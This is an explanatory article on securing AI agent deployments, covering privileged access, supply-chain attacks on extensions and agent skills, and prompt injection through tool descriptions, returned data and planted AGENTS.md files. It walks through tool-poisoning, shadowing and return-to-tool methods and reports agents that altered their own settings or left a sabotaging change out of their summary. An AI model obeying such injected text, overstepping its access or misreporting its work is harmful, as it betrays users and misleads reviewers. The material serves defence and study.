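# Security of trusted components and privileged access in AI agent deployments

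## What does an AI agent deployment trust, and with what access?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also look up the address, attach the file and send the letter itself. To do so, it needs passwords or their equivalent and software that other people wrote, such as connectors to mail and file services, add-ons and sometimes other agents. An organisation that deploys an agent therefore gives the agent and this software privileged access, meaning permission to read, change or execute things that an outsider cannot. The security of the deployment depends on what any of these programs could do with that access if it became malicious, was taken over by an attacker or followed the wrong instruction.

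### An office with four agents

A hypothetical small office runs four agents. A supervisor takes requests from staff and hands out the work. A researcher finds information, a validator decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, and an executor carries it out. The researcher, validator and executor are subagents, which are agents that receive their task from another agent and report back to it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in order to attack it. Their supervisor, though, was ordinary code that did not call a language model, and their tools changed a sandboxed table of old email headers, whereas the office has a live mail account.

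The agents act through tools, which are functions or services they can call, such as one that searches a folder or sends an email. An agent often gets its tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task; the office's executor has one for formatting letters to clients. An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that whoever presents it may do certain things, such as read a folder or send email from an account.

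Suppose an employee asks the system to email Dana, a client, the delivery date from the supplier's latest letter.

1. The supervisor reads the request and assigns it. The office relies on it to pass on the task that the employee actually set. Its token lets it start the other agents and write to the task record that all four share.
2. The researcher opens the supplier's letter and summarises it. It holds a read-only token for the project folder. The office relies on the summary, and also on the MCP server that fetches the letter to return it unaltered.
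3. The validator compares the proposed email with the request and approves it. It cannot open folders or send mail. It holds a signing key, a secret with which it marks an approval so that the executor can check where the approval came from.
4. The executor takes the approved action and calls the email tool. It holds a token for that tool and, because clients sometimes want attachments, another that reads every folder in the office, payroll included.
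5. The email tool, an MCP server from an outside developer, sends the message. It holds the token for the office's mail account, which covers reading the mailbox as well as sending from it.

A stranger wrote the letter in step 2. If the stranger included a request to attach the payroll file and copy in an outside address, an agent may act on it as though it came from the employee. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text placed in its input as an instruction. Safin and colleagues call it direct when the attacker controls the user's input or the system's instructions, and indirect when the agent retrieves the text from documents, search results or tool responses as it works. The supplier's letter is an example of indirect injection.

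### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted component is any part whose failure can break the security of the system. The word describes exposure, whereas in everyday speech it is praise. A trustworthy component is one that is unlikely to fail. A new bookkeeper who is given the keys to the safe becomes trusted in this sense, whether or not they are trustworthy.

All five parts of the office chain are trusted in this sense. The email tool became trusted when somebody pasted the mail token into its settings, and would be just as trusted if nobody had looked up its developer.

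A list of stored tokens also leaves out some trusted parts. A tool that reports exchange rates may hold no credential worth stealing, but its output goes into an agent's input. If the agent might obey that output, a failure of the tool can break security. One response is to stop relying on the language model's judgement for anything that matters. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes a design for linking security controls around agents in which an action suggested by the model counts only as data until deterministic code admits it, and the model's explanation carries no authority. The office would then depend on the admitting code instead, which people can at least read and test.

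### Hardy's compiler

The line about the payroll file exploits a weakness much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler its own permission, called the home files license, to write to files in the directory where it was stored.

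SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then requested that the operating system open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler contained no hostile code. Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. Refusing file names in other directories would remove a useful feature. Refusing names in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to files there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL would require changing the compiler again for every sensitive file added later. The debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers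 granted the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the failure occurred because the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. The customer lent it authority over the customer's files, and the license gave it authority over SYSX. The compiler should have written the debugging output under the customer's authority alone, but it had no way to specify that. This is why it is called a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two, and there were also permissions for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it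 contained fourteen logical operators.

### Ambient authority, capabilities and least privilege

When the compiler named the file BILL, the license applied automatically, without the compiler selecting it as the permission to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open when an entitled person walks up. Such doors also open when that person is acting on someone else's behalf.

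The office executor works in the same way. It asks to send a file to an address, and the tokens in its settings authorize the action. Some of the names it uses come from the employee's request (Dana, the delivery date), and others come from the supplier's letter (the payroll file, the outside address). The tokens work for both. The payroll file corresponds to BILL, and the token that covers every folder corresponds to the home files license.

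Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names. Hardy stressed that a capability both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The compiler would have held one capability for STAT and received another from the customer for the debugging file. A customer without access to BILL has no capability for BILL to pass on, and typing its name grants no access. In the office, the supervisor could give the executor a handle that allows one message to Dana and no access to payroll. The letter could still mention the payroll file, but the executor could not read it.

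This does not make confusion impossible. A program that holds separate authorities but tries every one of them on every request is still at risk, as Miller and colleagues point out. It has to keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it. Ordinary code can do that with a separate variable for each file. A language model receives the task, the letter and its list of tools as one run of text, so it has no comparably reliable way to do the same, and the software around the model should probably do it instead. A handle for mail to Dana also would not ensure that the date in the mail is right. Access tokens are rather poor capabilities when one token covers a whole mailbox and any copy of it works.

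Least privilege is the simpler rule that every program and user should operate with, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The office executor breaks the rule because preparing attachments for clients should not require access to the payroll folder. Tymshare's compiler also broke it because it needed access to only one file in SYSX but was given access to the whole directory.

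A narrower license would have protected BILL but not prevented the confusion. A customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, a case Hardy explicitly warns anyone attempting a fix to remember. Least privilege limits the damage a deputy can do, but a program whose job is to send email must still be allowed to send it.

The validator is there for a related reason. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, as in a lock that needs two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The validator provides this protection only if the executor cannot send mail without its approval, and a diagram of the four agents does not show whether it can. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports experiments that varied routing, authorization and execution separately, and concludes that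 the layout of communication between agents is not enough to establish that a system is safe.

### Three routes to compromise

A component is compromised when it serves an attacker, whether by design, by takeover or by deception. The attacker controls something different in each case.

Some components are hostile from the start. The developer of the email tool may have written it to send copies of the office's mail elsewhere. That developer controls the code and gets the credentials as soon as somebody at the office configures the tool. Hardy mentions this case, the Trojan horse, as the companion problem to the confused deputy, because anyone who runs a program gives it their authority.

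An attacker can also take over an honest component later, for instance by adding malicious code to an update or stealing a token. A stolen mail token gives access to the mailbox but not control of the tool's code, while a malicious update gives control of the code and access to any secret the code can read. In one attack that Safin and colleagues ran, a hostile routine replaced the validator and forged approvals without calling the language model. In a stronger version, the routine also had the signing key.

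An attacker who uses deception controls only text, and can achieve something only if a model acts on it. The component itself is not compromised. The supplier's letter changes no code and gives the attacker no token.

Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each with a single language model. When an attacker replaced the validator with hostile code and nothing else checked its decisions, every unsafe action was executed. This result follows from the set-up, since a validator running the attacker's code approves whatever the attacker wants. When the attacker instead put a forged approval in a retrieved document, no unsafe actions were executed. The validator treated the forgery as suspicious and rejected the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected 59% of the legitimate ones, so even the failed attack disrupted normal work. The failure of the forged approval is an empirical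 finding, but it covers only one model and one style of forgery, and the same paper cites earlier work in which agents with tools frequently followed injected instructions.

Each route needs different defences. Inspecting code before installation may expose a hostile email tool, but it won't stop malicious instructions in a letter that arrives next month. Cancelling a stolen token locks out the thief, but giving a deceived agent a new token does not make it harder to deceive. Training a model to disregard instructions in documents does not stop hostile code, which can run without persuading the model. Signed approvals prevent outsiders from forging the validator's consent, but *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* notes that a compromised signer can still supply false claims that satisfy the policy.

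An attacker may also combine routes. The threat model in *CONTINUITY* assumes the adversary controls all text from outside web pages, emails, documents, tool responses and remote agents. It also allows for a compromised component that signs invalid messages with its own key.

Narrow access helps regardless of how the attacker got in. How much it helps depends on each component's reach, which is everything the component could read, change or trigger if compromised. Reach is often wider than access because one component can act through another. For example, the validator cannot open a file or send a message, but if it wrongly approves an action, the executor can use its own tokens to carry that action out.

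| Component | Access it holds | Reach if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Starts the other agents; writes to the shared task record | Actions of all three subagents, through the tasks it sets |
| Researcher | Read-only token for the project folder | Project files; decisions of the validator and executor, through false summaries |
| Validator | Signing key for approvals | Any action that the executor will carry out on approval |
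| Executor | Tokens for every office folder and for the email tool | Every office file; mail to anyone in the office's name |
| Email tool | Token for the mail account | The whole mailbox; mail in the office's name; the executor's next steps, through the text it returns |
| Letter-formatting skill | None of its own; its scripts run with the executor's access | The same as the executor |

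## How does a trusted tool, extension or package turn hostile?

The office downloaded its email tool and letter-formatting skill, both written by others, and it will keep downloading new versions, often without anyone there noticing. Such software comes as packages, which are bundles of code that a computer can install by name. An extension is a package that adds functions to another program, such as a code editor. Developers upload packages to a registry, which stores them and sends them to anyone who requests them. People usually call a registry for extensions a marketplace.

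A new version of the email tool goes through several steps before it reaches the office. The developer changes the source code. An automated build system tests the code and assembles the version that users will install. The developer's publishing account uploads that version to a registry, which delivers it, sometimes from a cache of ready copies that speeds up downloads. In a supply chain attack, an attacker alters the code at any of these steps. The new version starts with the old one's mail token, so the attacker gets access to the office's mailbox.

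### Ways into a package

An attacker who steals a developer's publishing credential can upload a hostile version under the developer's name. The registry accepts it because the credential is genuine, and users see the familiar name, description and download count. The developer may not find out until someone complains.

Imitation is easier because it requires no theft, only a name that people will mistake for another. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing "Solidity Language", an imitation of a popular extension for a programming language. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes the case, using details from the antivirus company Kaspersky. The imitation had 54,000 downloads against the original's 61,000, and it ranked higher in search results, probably because it had been updated more recently. After it was removed,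 another copy appeared under the identical name. Its author had replaced the lowercase L in the real developer's surname with a capital I, which looks the same in the editor's typeface. The report describes one theft, and the download count doesn't show how many other people were victims.

Imitators also use the names of AI products. The OSV vulnerability database entry *MAL 2026 6415* lists every version of a package called anthropic-claude-latest as malicious. Pluto Security (2026), a security vendor, found a group of copied extensions on Open VSX, some with names related to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It found direct signs of the same hostile payload in 43 versions. Another 15 versions fitted the campaign's pattern but did not contain the payload when the company examined them.

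The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, an extension marketplace for editors built on the open-source code of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft reserves its own marketplace for its own products, so editors such as Cursor and Windsurf have to get their extensions elsewhere. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that, as a side effect, these editors automatically recommended extensions whose names nobody had registered on Open VSX. For example, they recommended a PostgreSQL extension to anyone who had that database installed. The first person to register one of these names could have supplied any code, and the editors would have recommended it. Koi, also a security vendor, demonstrated the problem with a harmless placeholder, so there were no victims.

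A package may also be harmless when a user installs it and turn hostile weeks later, perhaps because its author planned this from the start or because a new owner acquired it. Inspecting the first version doesn't help, because the hostile code isn't in it yet. The later version goes to people who already trust the package, and automatic updates install it without a new approval. The email tool postmark-mcp and an editor extension carrying the SleepyDuck malware both turned hostile this way.

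Finally, an attacker who gets into the build system or the marketplace can add hostile code without changing the developer's source, so reading the published source will not reveal it. Signing a release can expose this tampering if the user's software checks the signature. A marketplace is also a more valuable target than a single publishing account, because write access to its storage may let an attacker replace any extension it carries.

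Kaspersky says it detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to Business Standard. The vendor's count doesn't measure how many people installed the packages, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

### Why attackers want agent software

Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and of the person using it. It can therefore read the user's files and source code as soon as it starts. It can also find credentials that the owner has left within an agent's reach, because an agent that writes software has to run commands, install packages and log in to services. A hostile command is probably also harder to notice on a machine where an agent runs hundreds of legitimate ones a day.

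LayerX, a security vendor, showed that an extension in Cursor could read the local database where the editor kept session tokens and API keys, which give access to software services and typically charge usage to the key's owner. An attacker could disguise such an extension as a colour theme, and the user would see no permission prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys*. LayerX's published disclosure timeline lists the flaw as unfixed on 28 April 2026 and includes a reply arguing that the extension crosses no new boundary, because any local application with access to the user's files could do the same. This fairly describes how desktop computers usually work, but for a defender it means that installing an extension amounts to handing it the stored keys. LayerX wanted Cursor to isolate extensions from credentials and to keep the credentials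 in encrypted storage.

Keys to AI models have their own resale market. The security vendor Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The attackers mostly targeted environment variables, settings where programs commonly store passwords and keys. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group.

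Wiz tracked the stolen keys of two affected companies. Somebody tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key, which had restrictions on its use, appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale group. One address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million of them succeeded. Wiz estimates the combined usage at more than $100,000 at list prices, which may differ from what the companies paid. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, told Business Standard that some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed, but did not name them.

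### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code extension lets developers use the Claude Code coding agent inside VS Code and related editors. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of one such editor, Cursor, delivered tampered copies of the extension. According to CNA, this lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The copies carried the genuine extension's identifier, so a user who checked the publisher would have seen Anthropic's name.

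In findings published on 13 November, Cursor traced the attack to a key it had issued to a supplier, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Nobody had stolen Anthropic's publishing account.

1. Cursor shared data with Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, through a storage area in the cloud. Fireworks held an access key for this storage and exposed it. Inc. Russia dates the intrusion at Fireworks to 23 and 24 October, when attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.
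2. The key permitted only reading. The attacker copied records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, the setting that keeps their data out of model training. Some of the records contained credentials in plain text.
3. Those credentials opened online services that Cursor used internally. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* lists what they exposed: archived source code that was not in production, some support data, usage figures, conversation summaries and credentials that customers had once sent to support staff.
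4. Cursor's monitoring picked up unusual activity. The company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already held one that could publish to the marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.
5. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to write the tampered copies directly into the marketplace's cache.

Read access led to write access because people had left secrets in the records. The "read-only" label restricted what someone could do to the storage area with the key, but not what they could access with the secrets stored there. The office researcher's read-only token can likewise lead to wider access if someone has saved a password in a meeting note in the project folder.

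Early reports placed the tampering on Open VSX. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) stated that the copy it had examined came from there. The first version of Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* said the same, but the article later added an objection from a researcher at the security company Manifold Security. Hall, whose company Phorion discovered the tampering, placed it on Cursor's marketplace. Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) reports that Cursor later agreed with Hall and cleared Open VSX. This account is more credible, partly because Cursor places the failure on its own servers. Cursor's marketplace draws on Open VSX, so a copy altered in the cache could have looked as though it came from Open VSX, which may explain the confusion. Microsoft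 stated that neither its own marketplace nor the separate Claude Code package on npm, a registry for JavaScript code, had carried the malicious version.

The attacker had added a short program before the extension's normal code and left the rest of the extension unchanged. The program ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine through SSH, a standard method of remote login. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server that someone could use to get back into the machine, and set itself to run again whenever the computer restarted. Both Hall and Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describe this as a persistent backdoor, and uninstalling the extension did not remove it.

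The program also sent the attacker the machine's name, the username, the public IP address and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. Hall thinks the names told the attacker which machines held cloud credentials and were worth targeting.

Cursor says at most 5,000 users were exposed, counting everyone who requested the affected versions from the cache that day. The attacker could enter fewer machines than that, because remote login works only where SSH is on, and on most Windows and Mac machines the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. On Macs, a faulty check in the attacker's code often skipped the attempt to turn it on. Hall warned against relying on this fault, because a Mac with remote login already enabled was open to the attacker, and any other would become so if its owner enabled it later. Cursor's reassurance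 also does not cover Linux, where the program installed itself too. Neither Rojas nor Help Net Security reports how many machines were actually entered.

Most of the confirmed damage occurred in the earlier steps. The attacker took data from Cursor's internal services. Cursor says the stolen session records concerned fewer than 0.05% of users and that credentials were exposed for fewer than 0.01% of customers. The intrusion at Fireworks also harmed companies unconnected to the extension. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen, and that Notion, which makes software for shared documents, said under 1% of its workspaces were affected.

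### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026 Zenity Labs, a security vendor's research team, reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names, so they didn't need to break into anything. They left the copies harmless until they had collected a good number of installs, then made them hostile, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

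The addition directed the user's agent to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar files, package them with a description of the machine and send them off. This gave the attacker whatever access the agent already had, which for the office's letter-formatting skill would be the executor's access.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but that figure doesn't show how many people received the hostile text. Each download counts as an install, so a person who sets up a skill on three computers adds three to the total, and an automated system that reinstalls it every night adds one each night. Many of the installs may also date from the harmless period, and those users would have received the hostile text only if their copies were updated. Zenity could not say how many people the campaign had harmed. Cursor's ceiling of 5,000 is much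 smaller but is better evidence of exposure, because it counts users who requested specific bad versions on a specific day.

Zenity also found dozens of other skills that were malicious or dangerous. About 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to install malware. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names, which it believes attackers were holding for later use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified. This stopped new downloads, but anyone who had already installed one would have to delete it by hand.

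### TeamPCP and the theft of one credential after another

The Cursor attacker used one set of stolen credentials to find the next. A group known as TeamPCP has worked in a similar way across open-source software since March 2026. Business Standard reported that CloudSEK, a security vendor, described the campaign as still active and believed it to be the largest supply chain attack so far. CloudSEK's ranking depends on what one counts.

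CloudSEK lists cloud keys, repository tokens, SSH keys, package-publishing credentials, environment variables and AI provider keys among the stolen material. The publishing credentials and repository tokens are what allow such a campaign to spread:

1. A software project runs an outside tool in its build system, for example a scanner that looks for known security flaws. The build system also holds the project's publishing credential, because it uploads finished versions.
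2. Attackers release a hostile version of the scanner. The project's build system installs it and runs it, and the scanner copies the credential.
3. The attackers use the credential to publish a hostile version of the project itself.
4. Other projects that depend on this one install the hostile version in their own build systems, and the attackers collect another set of credentials.

The campaign hit two projects that fit this pattern well. Trivy is a security scanner maintained by Aqua, and many projects run it automatically during a build. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to various model providers, so an installation tends to hold a key for each provider. CloudSEK's list shows how attackers could get from a scanner to a gateway, but it does not identify the credential they used.

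One chain of thefts at Trivy, a security tool, is better documented. According to HEAL Security's summary of research by the security companies StepSecurity and Socket, attackers were using an AI-powered bot against GitHub Actions, the automated build service of the code-hosting site GitHub. They obtained a personal access token, which stands in for a developer's password, and used it to take over the repository that holds Trivy's source code. This let them push a tampered Trivy extension to Open VSX under the project's own name and reach the machines of developers who installed it. These findings do not by themselves show that TeamPCP was responsible.

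The code in the tampered extension looked for AI assistants already installed on the machine, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and GitHub's Copilot, and prompted them to search the computer thoroughly. It started each one in its most permissive mode, which lets the assistant act without asking the user for confirmation. The attackers therefore didn't need to write a search program. The code contained no conventional spyware, so security software that looks for known spyware would have had little to recognise. The developer had installed the assistant deliberately and had probably already approved its access to files.

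Business Standard reports that the TeamPCP campaign exposed credentials across thousands of downstream projects, which depended on a compromised package directly or through another package. This is a vendor's measure of exposure, and the report has no figure for projects where someone used the stolen credentials. CloudSEK also warns that a registry can withdraw a bad package within minutes, but the copied credentials keep working for weeks or months unless their owners replace them. For example, the developer of the office's email tool might have run a hostile scanner once, in March, and removed it the same day. If the developer didn't replace the publishing credential, an attacker could still use it to send the office a hostile version of the tool in the summer.

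## How can a tool misdirect an agent through text alone?

The hostile skills on skills.sh contained written directions, which the user's agent carried out. Any tool can contain such directions, even if its code does nothing malicious. If the developer of the office's email tool rewrites the tool's description, the executor reads the new description along with its other instructions. The executor may then act on it using its tokens for the office's folders, which the email tool does not have.

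### One context for requests, descriptions and data

A language model chooses each action based on its context, a single run of text that the surrounding software assembles. When the executor connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an explanation of the inputs for each one. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the description is free text, with no limit on its length or content. The agent's software copies the description unchanged into the context and later adds whatever the tool returns.

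Project instruction files reach the context too. A coding agent looks in its working folder for a file with a conventional name, such as AGENTS.md, where developers describe how they want the project's work done. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents trust these files by design.

When the executor is ready to write to Dana, its context may hold the employee's request, the email tool's description, parts of the supplier's letter and messages from the other agents. Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a document's. But the labels are also text, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. An operating system can refuse to open a file for a program that lacks permission, but no comparable mechanism stops a model from following an instruction in text labelled as a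 document. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that separating and marking the parts helps but is not yet reliable.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction that comes from outside the user's request, because a tool's description exists to explain when and how to use the tool, and an instruction file contains little except instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a scanner for suspicious wording on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It flagged nine, six of which merely mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to recommend it for a different job. It caught only 20 of the 45 attacks they tried. The model has to judge from the wording and the situation whether the user would want an instruction followed, and an attacker can word an instruction to look like one the user would want followed.

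### What a description can do

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that hiding instructions in tool descriptions, a technique called tool poisoning, could make the applications Claude Desktop and Cursor send out private data. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example in which a user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson and a poisoned description replaces the company's stock symbol with Tesla's. The agent plans the right steps but carries them out for the wrong company.

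A poisoned tool can misdirect an agent without running, because its description is in the context as soon as the agent loads the tool list. Shaikh and Montaruli cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded up to 84.2% of the time without the agent calling the tool.

A description can also change after someone has approved it, which Invariant Labs called a rug pull. Suppose the office approves an email tool described as "Sends an email", and a month later the server adds that every message should open with a remark about the weather. If the developer runs the server remotely, no file on the office's computers has changed and nobody there has an update to review. The agent's software could store a fingerprint of each description and check it against the current description at the next connection, but none of the software that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did so. They reported the problem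 to the maintainers of the MCP developer kit, who replied that the protection comes from reviewing the agent's tool calls. This helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad call. Fingerprint checks would also raise an alarm whenever an honest developer corrected a typo.

Finally, text from one server can alter how the agent uses a tool from another. Suppose the office adds a weather tool whose description includes an instruction to end every email with the forecast. When the executor calls the legitimate email tool to send Dana's message, it adds the forecast, even though the email tool is working correctly. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. The weather tool needs no credentials of its own for the attack to work. Attacks that referred to another server's tool were among the most successful that Shaikh and Montaruli tested.

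### Return-to-tool

Hostile text may also arrive in the data that a tool returns. Suppose the supplier's letter contains a note that any summary should include the date of the previous delivery. The researcher looks up that date in the project folder and adds it. Nobody at the office asked for this, but the researcher had permission to open the folder, and the request resembles its ordinary work.

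TrendAI, a business of the security vendor Trend Micro, calls attacks "return-to-tool" when such text makes an agent misuse its approved tools. The attacker supplies no code and steals no password beforehand. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes attacks on three test environments the company built.

1. **A support desk with a "read-only" database.** The agent answered customers' tickets from a database that also held login tokens. TrendAI submitted a ticket that read like an internal procedure, and the agent copied the tokens into a comment that the customer could see. The MCP server was supposed to prevent any writing, but a query could include a command that switched off the protection. Other researchers had published this flaw in August 2025. A packaged copy of the server, with more than 100,000 downloads, nevertheless remained available until early 2026.
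2. **A ticket-sorting agent.** This agent had only to give each ticket a priority, but it could write to the whole database. A ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with the attacker's passphrase, after which it set the priority as usual. Customers in such a system could no longer log in by email. TrendAI repeated the attack with six models, none of them newer than 2025.
3. **A passport check.** Customers uploaded an image of a passport, ordinary software converted it to text, and an agent entered the details in a database. Hidden text in one image led the agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record. The confirmation page then displayed them. The hidden text named no tool, so the agent worked out for itself which ones to use.

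TrendAI blames the attacks on the gap between the customer's permissions and the agent's, which is essentially the explanation Hardy gave for the compiler. In all three environments, the agent had more access than its work required. A support agent doesn't need to read login tokens, and an agent that records one passport doesn't need to read anyone else's. The support-desk attack also depended on an ordinary software bug. TrendAI doesn't publish a success rate for each model, so the cases show that the attacks can work, but not how often.

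Its claim that these attacks are invisible to existing defences is a little too strong. TrendAI itself notes that in the encryption case the logs would record every command, though under the agent's name.

### A text file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. The agent was following an instruction in an AGENTS.md file in the computer's Downloads folder. The file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the tests that followed.

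A website can save a file to Downloads without a click, and the operating system's warnings about downloaded programs do not apply to plain text. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer verified the automatic download with a harmless file.

Forever opened Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a folder containing the planted file and gave it a task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex ran the program the file specified. Most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator in place of the real package, which Forever ran once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and dull tone seem to have mattered.

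Codex also changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that later sessions loaded the attacker's server even in other folders and projects. Deleting the file from Downloads would not undo this, and once the settings have changed, the attack no longer depends on the model falling for the same text again.

Claude Code was harder to deceive, and the researchers wrote a different file for it that presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change sent the agent's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. The researchers then used a captured token to take over the account. The server could also pose as the model and send commands the next time Claude Code started in that folder. In about a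 fifth of tests, the file got Claude Code to start a helper agent that connected to the server immediately.

These rates don't allow a fair comparison of the products because the files and their aims differed. Codex also follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. This condition is plausible, since about half of Forever's customers run coding agents in that folder. However, Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts the percentages are based on.

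Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. This argument is more convincing for an agent reading the file than for an agent changing its own settings. The software around the model could require a person's approval before the agent changes them, as Claude Code normally does.

NVIDIA's security testers used a hostile code library to write an AGENTS.md file inside a Codex project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the danger of a compromised library, which can already run code. The attack does add little access, but a misleading summary also makes a human reviewer less likely to find the damage.

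### How often poisoned tools succeed

The broadest recent measurement comes from Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. They gave 18 models ordinary tasks with two MCP servers connected. The benign server offered five tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web, while the malicious server delivered one of 45 attacks, most often through a tool's description. The main aim was to make the agent send a planted secret to an address the researchers monitored.

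They repeated the tests with eleven frameworks (software packages that connect a model to its tools) and once with no framework. The runs took place on 22–24 July 2026. Of the 9,720 planned, 9,215 produced a verdict, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of these (22.9%).

The 22.9% success rate overstates the rate of actual theft because it counts events of unequal seriousness. The secret verifiably reached the monitored address in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to a tool on the hostile server, which only recorded the calls in the experiment. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put into them, so 2.8% probably understates the danger.

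The choice of framework usually made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Eight of the eleven frameworks, and the set-up without one, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of them checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed. Pydantic AI had a lower rate than most, 16.6%, because it rejects any tool with the same name as another, which blocked 14 of the attacks.

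The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes such servers as trusted. These servers are indeed trusted, but that trust does not ensure that any of them is safe.

The choice of model mattered far more, as a selection of the results shows.

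| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
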